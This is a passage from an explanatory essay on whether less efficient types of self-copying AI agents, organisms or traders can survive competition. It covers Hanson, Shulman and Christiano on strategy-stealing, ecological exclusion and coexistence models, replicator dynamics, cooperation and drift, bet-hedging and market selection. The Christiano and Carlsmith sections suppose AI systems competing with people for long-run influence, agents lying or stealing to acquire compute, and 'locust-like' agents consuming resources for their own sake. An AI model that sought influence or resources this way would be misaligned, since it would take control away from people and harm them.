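Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he doesn't claim that this future is likely. The premise about catching up is the furthest from present conditions, because a company whose AI agents fall behind can still buy more chips or adopt a better method, and a new design can overtake an older one that has far more copies.

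### Copying first and spending later

The calculation for the 1% spender assumes that it spends throughout the race, but an agent that cares about other things can wait until the race is over to spend anything. The researcher Carl Shulman made this point in reply to Hanson's argument. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to expand. If the first expands as fast as the second and turns its resources into happy lives only at the end, it should get close to half of everything.

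Such an agent still has to carry the instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman estimates that this burden would be tiny, because a self-copying probe already needs a huge store of information and heavy machinery. If the extra instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, which is far less than the differences caused by luck along the way.

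The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition for space has to end. The cumulative advantage therefore stays small, as it does for a type that spends 1% on other goals while a population grows to a fixed size. If space were unlimited, even an advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. Colonists that travel straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations, so their founders' values might last even if other values would make colonists slightly faster.

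Hanson partly answers this in his 2008 essay, where he argues that frontier colonists could stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally left a few settlers behind. Selection at the frontier acts only weakly against this because it is such a small disadvantage. The settlers would then fill the regions behind the frontier, and even a moderately developed colony could defend itself against later arrivals. So the eventual use of most colonised space could depend on values that selection had hardly affected.

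The general form of this reply is the strategy-stealing assumption. Its name comes from a proof about two-player games in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as though they were second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

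In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is roughly that any plan an AI could use to gain influence over the distant future is also available to people with similar resources and AI systems that work for them. People need to gain flexible influence, which they can use later for whatever they turn out to want. If the assumption holds, each side keeps roughly the share of influence it starts with.

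People also want things now, but Christiano treats this as a one-time disadvantage. Someone who spends half their wealth today and invests the rest as well as any rival loses half their starting stake, but their share then stays constant. An agent that continually spends 1% of its income keeps losing share for as long as the competition lasts.

### Where the reply breaks down

In the game, the rules guarantee that both players have the same moves. Nothing guarantees this for competing agents, and people may not even understand an AI's plan well enough to copy it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asked in a 2025 talk whether goodness can compete, listed several other ways in which an agent's values might put it at a disadvantage even if it is patient. They can affect every part of the growth rate:

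- An agent that refuses to lie or steal may acquire less compute, which lowers a.
- An agent that wants its successors to share its values may have to check each copy carefully, which lowers y.
- An agent that protects vulnerable people has to pay for their protection throughout the race, which raises c.
- The people it protects also give its enemies something to attack. If it sacrifices some of its own agents to defend them, d rises.

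An agent that values keeping its promises can't put this off until the race is over. If it broke its promises during the race and kept them afterwards, it would no longer have the values it was trying to preserve.

Taking time to think before starting to copy itself also reduces an agent's share. If agents double every 10 days, one that starts 30 days after its rival has an eighth as many agents from then on. A rival that started at the same time but grew 1% faster would need more than eight years to build the same lead. An agent that wants to do good could therefore lose more share by taking time to decide what is good than by devoting a modest part of its resources to doing good for years.

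An agent that copies a rival's wasteful strategy can also preserve its share while destroying much of the resource it wanted to use. In the shared pool of 1,000 units, the thrifty agent ends up with 78 agents and its rival with 232. If the thrifty agent adopts the rival's method, each ends up with 126. The agent that switched gains, but the total falls from 310 to 252. If both had been thrifty, the total would have been 1,002. Two agents that wanted as many copies as possible would prefer to agree on thrift, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

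Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival that wouldn't want such an agreement. He calls it "locust-like" because it values growing and consuming resources for their own sake. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A patient agent that wants to use the galaxies later can't do this everywhere, because it would have nothing left to use. If it refuses to burn them, it falls behind. How much it loses depends on how much speed the burning adds, which nobody knows.

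The reply also holds only if the race ends. In a full population where agents run for a year on average and compete for each vacancy, a lineage loses share whenever it starts spending on other goals. A patient lineage that reached half the population and then spent half its compute on other goals would fall to 1% in under nine years. It would keep its share only if rivals couldn't take its machines. Shulman and Hanson both expect distance to protect colonies in space, although Carlsmith thinks people are too confident that defence there will be easier than attack. Agents that rent servers by the hour don't have this protection.

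A lineage that delays spending on its other goals must also preserve its plan to spend later. While all agents are copying at full speed, one that plans to spend later has no advantage or disadvantage over one that never will, so selection neither removes the plan nor repairs it. The plan lasts only as long as each copy inherits it intact or the agents deliberately check for it. If some members of the lineage have lost the plan by the time the others begin to spend, those members will gain share wherever competition continues.

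How serious these problems are depends on which rivals appear. Carlsmith concedes that it is easy to show an agent's values put it at a disadvantage if one can invent the opponent. A locust-like rival has to arise and gain enough resources to matter. But he expects selection to push agents toward becoming like locusts, because those that begin to value growth for its own sake will spend less on anything else. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such competition, even though the power to enforce them would itself be dangerous.

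## When efficient and less efficient types can coexist

A less efficient type can keep a share of the population, even if nobody restrains its rivals, provided its growth depends partly on a resource its rivals use less. Ecologists developed this theory for species that live on the same food. It starts with the case of a single limiting resource, where types normally can't coexist.

### One limiting resource

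Suppose agents can start copies only on idle machines, and a machine becomes idle again when its agent shuts down. With R idle machines, type i grows at the rate

rᵢ = kᵢR − dᵢ

where kᵢ is its copying rate per idle machine and dᵢ its shutdown rate. The type breaks even when R equals

R*ᵢ = dᵢ/kᵢ

With more idle machines than this it grows and fills some of them. With fewer it shrinks.

Suppose A copies at a rate of 0.002 a day per idle machine and shuts down at a rate of 0.1 a day, so its R* is 50. B copies half as fast, but its agents run longer, with a shutdown rate of 0.04 a day, so its R* is 40.

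| Idle machines | A's growth per day | B's growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 16% |
| 60 | 2% | 2% |
| 45 | −1% | 0.5% |
| 40 | −2% | 0% |

A gains share while machines are plentiful, but as the population grows and the number of idle machines falls below 60, B gains share instead. B keeps filling machines until only 40 are idle, which is too few to sustain A, whose numbers then halve about every 35 days. In the earlier example, the wasteful type won the shared pool because nothing refilled it. Here machines keep becoming available, so the competition continues until one type is left.

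A type's R* is the lowest level of the limiting resource at which it can persist. The general result, known as the R* rule, is that the type with the lowest R* excludes all the others. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) credit the rule to MacArthur, to León and Tumpson, and to the ecologist David Tilman. *Competition between cyanobacteria and green algae at low versus elevated CO2* describes how, with many types, each starts to decline when the resource falls below its own R*, until only the type with the lowest R* remains.

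The proof is another cumulative-advantage argument. Divide each type's logarithmic growth by its k and subtract:

d/dt (ln n_B/k_B − ln n_A/k_A) = (R − R*_B) − (R − R*_A) = R*_A − R*_B

The number of idle machines cancels out, so the left side grows at a constant rate however R varies. B's population can't exceed the number of machines, so A's must fall to zero.

The cancellation works only if growth depends linearly on the resource. *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* (2018) lists this among the usual assumptions, along with no random environmental change and no interaction between types except through the resources. For example, if B's copying rate levels off when many machines are idle but A's doesn't, swings between surplus and shortage can sometimes let both types persist.

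Tests on living species have mostly supported the rule. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests supported the theory's predictions, and a review of 25 phytoplankton studies, all but two of which strongly supported it.

### Renting compute

Agents that rent their hardware compete through its price. Suppose A earns $1.10 per GPU-hour (an hour on one AI chip) and B earns $1.00. Each agent occupies one GPU. It spends any surplus on new copies, which cost $240 each to set up, and losses force agents to shut down at the corresponding rate. At a price of p dollars per GPU-hour, a type that earns v grows at

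r = 24(v − p)/240 = 0.1(v − p) per day

If the number of GPUs is fixed and all are in use, the average growth rate must be zero, so the price equals the population's average earnings. With equal numbers of A and B, the price is $1.05, so each A agent makes five cents an hour and each B agent loses five. As A agents multiply, they bid the price up towards $1.10, and each B agent's loss approaches ten cents an hour. A's growth advantage is 0.01 a day throughout, so B falls from half the population to 1% in about 460 days.

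This is the R* rule with scarcity measured by price. The type that can pay the most for compute and still break even excludes the rest. Growth in the supply of GPUs lowers the price, but in this example B's numbers would keep rising only if the supply grew by more than 1% a day, or about 38-fold a year, and even then B would lose share.

B can avoid the rental market by owning its machines. If electricity costs 30 cents per GPU-hour, a B agent on its own GPU makes 70 cents an hour whatever the rental price is. However, its owner could make 80 cents by renting the GPU to an A agent for $1.10, so B keeps running there only if the owner accepts the lower profit or can't find a tenant. If owners reinvest their profits in more hardware, A's owners will buy more than B's, so B's share can shrink even if it survives.

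B can also survive on a task that A does worse. Suppose B initially earns $1.15 per GPU-hour translating documents, A would earn $1.05, and every hundred B agents translating lower B's earnings by a cent. If a GPU-hour costs $1.10, B grows to 500 agents and stops, keeping 5% of a population of 10,000 indefinitely.

To survive by translating, B has to earn more per GPU-hour than A does at translation. Being less inferior at translation than at other work isn't enough. Suppose B earns $1.00 per GPU-hour translating and 90 cents coding, while A earns $1.05 and $1.10. If A and B were countries, B's comparative advantage in translation would keep it employed, because A's workers couldn't do both jobs at once. But A agents can copy themselves. Once a shortage of translators has raised translation pay by 5%, an A agent earns as much translating as coding, and new A copies meet the demand. B would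 then earn about $1.05, still less than the GPU's rent.

### A second resource

Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, defined a resource as anything a population consumes whose greater availability increases the population's growth rate over some range. Demand for translation is also a resource in this sense, and B survived because it could persist at a level of demand too low to sustain A.

Two types can also coexist when both need the same two resources. Suppose agents need processing and memory, and whichever is scarcer limits their growth. Type A's population holds steady with 10 units of free processing and 30 of free memory, and type B's with 30 and 10. Both populations hold steady when 30 units of each are free, and more memory would then help only A, while more processing would help only B.

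Tilman's main condition for stability is that each type must consume proportionately more of the resource that limits it more. Let each A agent occupy 1 unit of processing and 4 of memory, and each B agent 4 and 1. If the machines hold P units of processing and M of memory beyond the 30 that stay free, the numbers are

n_A = (4M − P)/15 and n_B = (4P − M)/15

With 1,000 units of processing and 2,000 of memory, there are about 467 A agents and 133 B agents. Both types persist as long as there is less than four times as much of one resource as of the other. With 1,000 units of processing and 5,000 of memory, only A remains. If the two types swapped consumption patterns but not requirements, each would use up mainly what the other needed. The balance would then be unstable, and the starting numbers would determine which type excluded the other.

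A second resource doesn't help B if A can persist at lower levels of both, because A then displaces B wherever B could live. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) credits MacArthur and Levins with extending the exclusion principle in the 1960s. In the extended version, the species coexisting at a steady state can't outnumber the resources. The proof for one resource also works for several if growth is linear in the resource levels. When there are more types than resources, some weighted sum of the logarithms of their numbers changes at a constant rate, whatever the resource levels. Except by coincidence, that rate isn't zero, so at least one type is forced towards extinction. *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* (2026) uses the same kind of logarithmic function to show that some species in its model can't persist.

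Lakes and oceans contain far more species of plankton than the competitive exclusion principle seems to allow, which ecologists call the paradox of the plankton. One answer is that the principle's assumptions are too strict. *Effective Resource-Competition Model for Species Coexistence* (2021) adds effects of spatial structure to the standard model and finds that many species can share a few resources. A real computing market is also patchy and constantly changing, so the number of resources is a poor guide to how many types of agents would survive in it.

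### The mutual-invasion test

Two types, A and B, coexist if each increases in number when a few of its agents are added to a settled population of the other, because neither can then push the other out. Checking this is often easier than calculating where a mixed population ends up.

Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, work through the test for a standard model of competition:

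growth rate of A = g_A(1 − a_AA n_A − a_AB n_B)

Here g_A is A's maximum growth rate, a_AA is the fraction by which each A agent reduces it, and a_AB is the fraction by which each B agent reduces it. B's equation has the same form. Alone, B settles at 1/a_BB agents. A few A agents added to that population grow at rate g_A(1 − a_AB/a_BB), which is positive if a_AB is smaller than a_BB. Likewise, B can invade if a_BA is smaller than a_AA. So for the two types to coexist, each must limit itself more than it limits the other.

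Suppose A would fill 1,000 places alone and B would fill 800, so that a_AA = 0.001 and a_BB = 0.00125. If a_AB = 0.0006 and a_BA = 0.0009, each type can invade a population of the other. The population settles at about 915 A agents and 141 B agents, so B makes up 13% of the total.

The two conditions can be rewritten in terms of the types' niche overlap, ρ, and their fitness ratio, κ_A/κ_B:

ρ = √(a_AB a_BA / (a_AA a_BB))

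κ_A/κ_B = √(a_BA a_BB / (a_AB a_AA))

The types coexist if ρ < κ_A/κ_B < 1/ρ, where ρ is the overlap and κ_A/κ_B is the fitness ratio. In the example, the overlap is 0.66, so the upper limit on the fitness ratio is 1.52. The actual ratio is 1.37, so the types coexist. If operators standardised their machines and the overlap rose to 0.8, the limit would drop to 1.25 and B would die out, even with the same fitness ratio.

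Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, distinguished two ways of helping a weaker competitor. Equalising mechanisms reduce the average difference in fitness. Stabilising mechanisms increase how much each type limits itself relative to how much it limits others. Only stabilising mechanisms can produce stable coexistence. If the overlap is 1, the permitted range shrinks to a single point, and halving A's advantage only doubles the time B takes to disappear.

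*Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* reports an experiment in which cultures started with very different mixtures of two phytoplankton, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis*, and converged smoothly on the same mixture. The two species had almost the same R* for phosphorus, so if they had competed only for phosphorus, their shares should have drifted more or less at random. They also used different parts of the light spectrum, which stabilised the competition.

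In practice the two effects are hard to separate. Moving B to a different kind of chip reduces its overlap with A but also changes B's running costs. Song and colleagues find that such interdependence is almost universal in models that represent resources explicitly, and that it can reverse the expected benefit of reducing overlap. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, warn that biologists have often oversimplified the distinction to justify false claims. They also criticise the claim that Chesson's theory proves that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably.

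The invasion test also becomes unreliable with three or more types. For example, type B might invade and drive out type C, which it needs for protection from type A. Passing every invasion test therefore doesn't guarantee that all the types survive. Some communities also persist even though their members could not return if lost.

### Payoffs that depend on who else is present

A type's fitness can also depend directly on which strategies the other agents use. Suppose agents meet at random, and let w_AB be the growth rate of an A agent that meets a B agent, and so on for the other pairs. If x is B's share, the growth rates are

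r_A = (1 − x)w_AA + x w_AB

r_B = (1 − x)w_BA + x w_BB

Let u = w_BA − w_AA be B's advantage when it is rare, and v = w_AB − w_BB A's advantage when A is rare. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)u − xv]

The square bracket is zero at

x* = u/(u + v)

If u and v are both positive, each type can invade the other, and B's share moves to x* from any mixed starting point. If u is positive and v is negative, B takes over. If u is negative and v is positive, A takes over. If both are negative, neither type can invade when rare, so B takes over if its share starts above x* and dies out if its share starts below x*.

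Suppose B agents solve problems and publish the answers, while A agents mostly reuse them. B grows by 4% a day among other B agents and 2% among A agents. A grows by 6% a day among B agents but only 1% among other A agents, where there is little to reuse. Then u = 1 and v = 2, so B settles at one third of the population. Both types now grow by about 2.7% a day, which is slower than the 4% at which B grew before A arrived. B can't win back its lost share, because A grows faster than B whenever B holds more than a third of the population.

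Incompatible software can make the outcome depend on starting shares. Suppose agents gain by trading work with others that use the same protocol. A agents grow by 5% a day when trading among themselves, B agents by 4%, and agents in mixed pairs by 1%. Then u = −4 and v = −3, so x* is 4/7, or about 57%. If B already has more than 57% of the population, A dies out even though its protocol is better, unless A agents can trade mainly with one another.

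### Cooperation among copies

Helping others lowers an agent's own fitness, and in a randomly mixed population free-riders receive the same help without that loss. But copies may interact mostly with each other, in which case the benefits of helping go mostly to agents that also help.

Suppose helping costs an agent m copies and gives its partner h. With probability q the partner is a copy with the same strategy. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the population, of which helpers make up a share x. A helper meets another helper with probability q + (1 − q)x, and a free-rider meets one with probability (1 − q)x. The difference is q, so helpers leave qh − m more copies than free-riders, and helping spreads if

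qh > m

This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who used it in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. If the helper makes one fewer copy and the recipient makes three more, q has to exceed one third for selection to favor helping. Agents that deal only with exact copies of themselves have a q of 1, so selection favors any help that gives the recipient more copies than the helper loses.

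A strategy that depends on copies meeting each other fails when they stop meeting. An agent that sells its services on an open market deals mostly with strangers, so its q is close to zero. Helpers that recognise relatives by a name or file signature can also end up supporting an altered copy that keeps the name or signature but no longer helps. If one lineage already holds all the machines within reach, extra copies of a relative can only displace other relatives, so the help yields nothing even if q is 1.

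An agent can also gain from its own contribution. In *How public can public goods be?*, microbes that produce a shared resource outcompete those that don't if they gain more from the portion they keep than they lose by producing the resource. In larger groups, a contributor gets back less of what it puts in. If each contributor puts in one unit and the group doubles the total and divides it equally, a contributor gets back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four, but only 3% of a unit in a group of 64. Contributing then spreads only if q exceeds 33% in the smaller group and 49% in the larger.

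Group selection works on the same principle. Take two groups of 100 agents, one with 80 helpers and 20 free-riders, the other with 20 helpers and 80 free-riders. Each agent leaves one copy plus twice the helpers' share of its group, except that helpers leave 0.3 fewer. After one generation, the share of helpers has fallen from 80% to 78% in the first group and from 20% to 16% in the second. But their overall share has risen from 50% to 56%, because the group with more helpers grew much faster. This rise can last only if new groups form regularly, with helpers more concentrated in some than in others, because free-riders eventually take over inside any group that stays as it is.

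### Hundreds of LLM agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how cooperation fares when language models write the strategies. It simulated 512 users whose assistants play 20-round games against each other. Each user chooses one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. Each model had already written 512 strategies for each combination of attitude and game, first in ordinary language and then in code.

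In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows unless everyone harvests intensively in any one round, which destroys it permanently.

Each generation, users play four games in groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude, with a higher probability if the peer earned more. Payoffs range from 0 to 1, and even the largest possible gap raises the probability of copying from 50% to only 73%. Random changes occasionally reset a user's model or attitude. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

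| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish setups dominated all three games in large groups. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of Collective agents by chance. Their robustness check casts some doubt on this, because playing 16 games per generation instead of four should average out most of that luck, but the Collective shares barely changed. Group size may matter more directly. In a group of four, an agent gets back half of what it contributes, and its contribution makes up a third of what each other player sees before deciding what to do next.

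The Collective minority that survives in the large groups is weak evidence of coexistence, because random changes of attitude keep creating new Collective users. The "Selfish" label is also a poor guide to behaviour. With selection four times as strong, Collective users in the small-group common pool game fell to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. This happened because Gemini's Selfish strategies, which harvest with restraint in small groups, had taken over.

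The simulation leaves out most of what sustains cooperation elsewhere. Agents are anonymous, can't communicate and keep the same code for the whole game, so they can't build reputations or negotiate. The models were also small and ran at low reasoning effort. Users' choices of setup spread in the simulation, but the agents don't copy themselves, so nothing in the design makes copies more likely to meet each other, which is the condition under which Hamilton's rule favours helping.

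### A model with group boundaries

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) built such a condition into a model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, though their model concerns people's strategies for using AI. "Complement" users ask an AI for suggestions and do most of the work themselves, while "substitute" users let it produce most of the output. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person around, with some error and variation in the results. The model assumes that both uses of AI reduce the error and variation, and that substitution reduces them more.

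Substitute users do better on average in any given generation, but progress depends on rare learners who surpass the person they copied, which requires variation. In one comparison, complement use cuts error by 20% and variation by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half. The population that adopted substitution led at first, but the one that adopted complement use overtook it after 18 generations. The paper's approximate formula, with its baseline values for 1,000 people, implies that a population of complement users would advance about twice as fast per generation.

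Rare innovators don't give complement users an advantage in a well-mixed population, because substitute users can copy them too. When Zhong and colleagues put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, only the substitution strategy survived.

In one simulation with the population divided into three groups, people picked up AI habits from their own group 85% of the time and from the whole population otherwise, and complement use became dominant. A wider set of runs suggests that the within-group share usually has to be above 90% for this to happen. When the share is lower, substitution spreads into the complement users' group before the slower advantage of complement use has built up.

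Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation, and its main result depends on the assumed loss of variation. They also didn't model the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning, which could offset some of that loss.

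## Chance, shared risk and the growth of wealth

A less efficient type can last without a niche or helpful relatives if it is lucky. In most of the calculations so far, each type grows at its expected rate, which is reasonable when there are many agents and their luck is independent. Luck can outweigh a difference in efficiency if the population is small, or in a population of any size if all the copies of a type share the same luck.

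### The Moran process

The statistician Patrick Moran proposed the standard model of luck in small populations in 1958. The number of agents stays fixed at N. At each step, one agent copies itself and one agent picked at random shuts down. An agent's chance of copying itself is proportional to its fitness. Eventually one type holds all N places, which biologists call fixation, and the other type cannot return in this model. The random changes in each type's share along the way are called genetic drift.

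Suppose a newcomer type has w times the fitness of the residents and currently has i agents. It gains a place when a newcomer copies and a resident shuts down, and it loses one when the reverse happens. A gain is always w times as likely as a loss, whatever i is, and this keeps the expected value of w^(−i) constant from step to step. If P is the probability of fixation, i ends at N with probability P and at 0 otherwise, so the expected value ends as P w^(−N) + (1 − P). Setting this equal to the starting value gives

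P = (1 − w^(−i)) / (1 − w^(−N))

For a neutral newcomer, with w = 1, the probability is simply i/N. The table shows the chance that a single newcomer takes over.

| Population | 1% advantage | No difference | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.1% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.01% | practically zero |

The worse newcomer has more than a third of the better one's chance among 100 agents, but almost none of it among 1,000. As a rule of thumb, a difference in fitness has little effect on which type wins if it is much smaller than 1/N. With 100 agents, a 1% difference is borderline.

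A better type also needs luck to take over. If a single agent with a 1% advantage appears, its line has about a 99% chance of dying out, usually while it still has only a few members. This is true however large the population is. The better type would have to arrive about 70 separate times to have an even chance of taking over.

The agent that spends 1% of its compute on other goals copies 1% more slowly than its rival, so w = 0.99. If its type starts as half of a population of 100, it has a 38% chance of driving the rival out. If it starts as half of a population of 1,000, the chance is 0.7%.

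In a closed population, drift also eventually eliminates one of two equally efficient types. If they start with equal numbers, this takes about 0.69N agent lifetimes on average, where N is the population size. For agents that run for 10 days, that is about two years with 100 agents and 190 years with 10,000.

Drift depends on how many agents contribute to later generations, not on how many are running. If an operator resets a fleet of 10,000 every month by copying ten agents picked at random, chance matters about as much as it would in a population of ten. A type then needs an advantage of roughly 10% over the month before selection has much effect.

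### Risks that all copies share

In the Moran process, an agent's luck is independent of its copies' luck. Real software agents often share risks. If a company withdraws a model, every agent that rents it stops, and an attacker who finds a security hole in one agent can use it against all its copies. Having more copies of the same program doesn't protect against such events.

Suppose type C doubles in a good generation and shrinks to 0.4 times its size in a bad one. Good and bad generations are equally likely, and each one affects all C agents alike. Type D grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation. C's average growth factor is 1.2, yet one good generation and one bad one leave it with 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its original numbers. Its long-run growth factor per generation is therefore √0.8, or about 0.89. After 100 generations, half of them good, C has shrunk by a factor of about 70,000, while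 D has grown about 132-fold.

C's expected number after 100 generations is still 83 million times its starting number. Nearly all of that comes from rare runs with far more good generations than bad. C has a 38% chance of having outgrown D after 10 generations, but a 3% chance after 100.

The general rule follows from taking logarithms. If a type multiplies by W₁ in the first generation, W₂ in the second and so on, then

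ln N_T = ln N₀ + ln W₁ + ln W₂ + … + ln W_T

When the generations are independent and equally risky, the average of the logarithms approaches its expected value. The long-run growth factor is therefore

G = e^(E[ln W])

This is the geometric mean of W. The cumulative advantage of one type over another is the sum of the differences between the logarithms of their W values, so in the long run the type with the higher geometric mean wins, even if its fitness, in the sense of the expected number of copies, is lower.

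*Non-genetic variability* (2020) derives a useful approximation for small fluctuations:

E[ln W] ≈ ln(mean of W) − variance of W / (2 × mean²)

Less variation usually means faster long-run growth, but *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) points out that this can fail when the distribution is skewed towards rare large gains. For example, a type that multiplies by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance has a mean of 1 and a geometric mean of 0.866. Another type multiplies by 0.8 in 19 generations out of 20 and by 4.8 in the remaining one. Its mean is also 1 and its variance is higher, but its geometric mean is also higher, at 0.875.

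If each C agent had good and bad generations independently of the others, a large population of them would grow by 20% a generation and easily beat D. Partial independence also helps. If C agents rent from two suppliers whose good and bad generations are independent, and the lineage splits its new copies evenly between them each generation, C's long-run factor rises from 0.89 to 1.04. With three suppliers it rises to 1.09, and C overtakes D.

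### Bet-hedging and the Kelly criterion

A lineage can also protect itself by having its copies act differently. In the model by Lo and Zhao, each agent chooses between two actions, and only those that choose the right one for that generation's environment reproduce, leaving m copies each. If the first action is right with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it, the expected logarithmic growth is

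p ln(mf) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − f))

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so the best fraction is f = p. With any other fraction, the lineage grows more slowly, and Lo and Zhao call the shortfall its growth regret.

Suppose the first action is right 70% of the time and m is 2. If every agent chooses it, the lineage grows by an average factor of 1.4 per generation but has a 3% chance of surviving 10 generations. If 70% choose it, the average factor falls to 1.16, but one bad generation can't wipe out the lineage, and its long-run growth factor is 1.09 per generation.

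All these agents can run the same program, as long as it picks the first action with probability 0.7 and each copy draws its own random number. If the copies also inherit the state of the random number generator, they all pick the same action and die out together.

Biologists call this bet-hedging, which *Non-genetic variability* defines as giving up some arithmetic mean fitness for a higher geometric mean. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Dan Cohen on why annual plants leave some seeds ungerminated. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020), bet-hedging has been hard to identify in the wild, so its mathematics is better established than its importance in nature.

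The same formula appears in gambling. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) describes a gambler who divides all her wealth among the horses in a race. If horse x wins, her wealth is multiplied by the fraction she bet on it times the odds. The odds only add a constant to her expected logarithmic growth, so whatever the odds, her best policy is to bet on each horse in proportion to its true chance of winning. This is a case of the Kelly criterion, published by John Kelly in 1956, which selects the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

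The criterion also shows how much of a risky option to take. Suppose a lineage assigns a fraction k of its agents to C's method each generation and the rest to D's. It multiplies by 1.05 + 0.95k in a good generation and by 1.05 − 0.65k in a bad one. The best k is about a quarter, which gives a long-run factor of 1.069. The lineage therefore grows faster than D, even though C's method would ruin it if every agent used it. But the lineage has to reassign its agents every generation, because if the agents using C's method passed it on to all their copies, they would be a separate type, and D would displace them.

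Maximising the geometric mean can still be too risky for a small population. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates up to 100 organisms in an environment that switches at random between good and harsh. Fast growers reproduce at a rate of 1.0 in good times and die at the same rate in harsh times, while hardy organisms reproduce at 0.2 and die at 0.1. Each organism inherits a strategy, which is the proportion of its offspring that are fast growers.

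Growth was highest with about 80% fast growers, but extinction was least likely with almost no fast growers. When strategies could mutate, the population settled on average between these two mixes. Larger populations came closer to the fastest-growing strategy. The averages combine many runs, each restarted after an extinction, so safer strategies count for more partly because they last longer in each run.

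### Agents that live on what they earn

An agent that pays for its own compute can make more copies only if it can afford them. A type's share of total wealth therefore follows the replicator equation, with the growth rate of its wealth after spending replacing that of its numbers. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses this equation for rational and less rational traders. In its model, the rational traders' advantage shrinks linearly as their share grows. If the advantage reaches zero before they hold all the wealth, both types keep a share.

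Economists had long expected a simpler outcome. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms that survive are those that make profits, whether through skill or luck. Milton Friedman concluded in 1953 that economists could therefore assume that surviving firms maximise their profits. Others extended the argument to investors, and the general claim that markets remove the less rational became known as the market selection hypothesis. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) emphasises that Alchian's version was weaker. In his version, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so if all are inefficient, the least inefficient one survives.

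Blume and Easley also review models in which profit-maximising firms fail. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out all reserves above some ceiling, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. An AI agent whose owner withdraws all its surplus would face the same danger. In another model, prices depend on which firms hold the capital, so the firms' relative profitability keeps changing and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

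### When accurate traders win

The hypothesis works best in a complete market, where traders can buy, for each possible future event, a claim that pays out if it happens. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives an example in which traders bet on one of two events each period. They all reinvest the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the events according to the probabilities they assign. When an event happens, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The shares of Lo and Zhao's lineages change by the same rule, with the fraction of a lineage that chooses each action replacing the probability a trader assigns to each event.

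Suppose an event happens 60% of the time. One trader knows this, while another believes the probability is 70%. The ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's is multiplied by 7/6 when the event happens and by 3/4 when it doesn't. The logarithm of this ratio falls by about 0.023 per period on average, so if the second trader starts with half the total wealth, they typically have 1% of it after about 200 periods.

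Saving more can make up for this. If the first trader reinvests 95% of her wealth each period and the second reinvests 98%, the second gains 0.031 a period from saving and loses 0.023 from his mistaken belief. He eventually owns almost everything. In general, Blume and Easley rank these traders by a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − distance of beliefs from the truth

The discount factor measures how much a trader values consumption next period compared with consumption now. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much mistaken beliefs reduce logarithmic growth. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes.

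When two traders are equally accurate, their shares of wealth don't settle into a stable balance. If an event happens half the time, a trader who believes its probability is 40% and one who believes it is 60% are equally wrong. Their relative wealth then drifts at random, and each repeatedly ends up with nearly everything.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that when traders choose their own savings and have the same discount factor, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. He also summarises an earlier result by Blume and Easley. If everyone has the same savings rule, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all of it. If no trader does this, the most successful traders aren't necessarily the most accurate.

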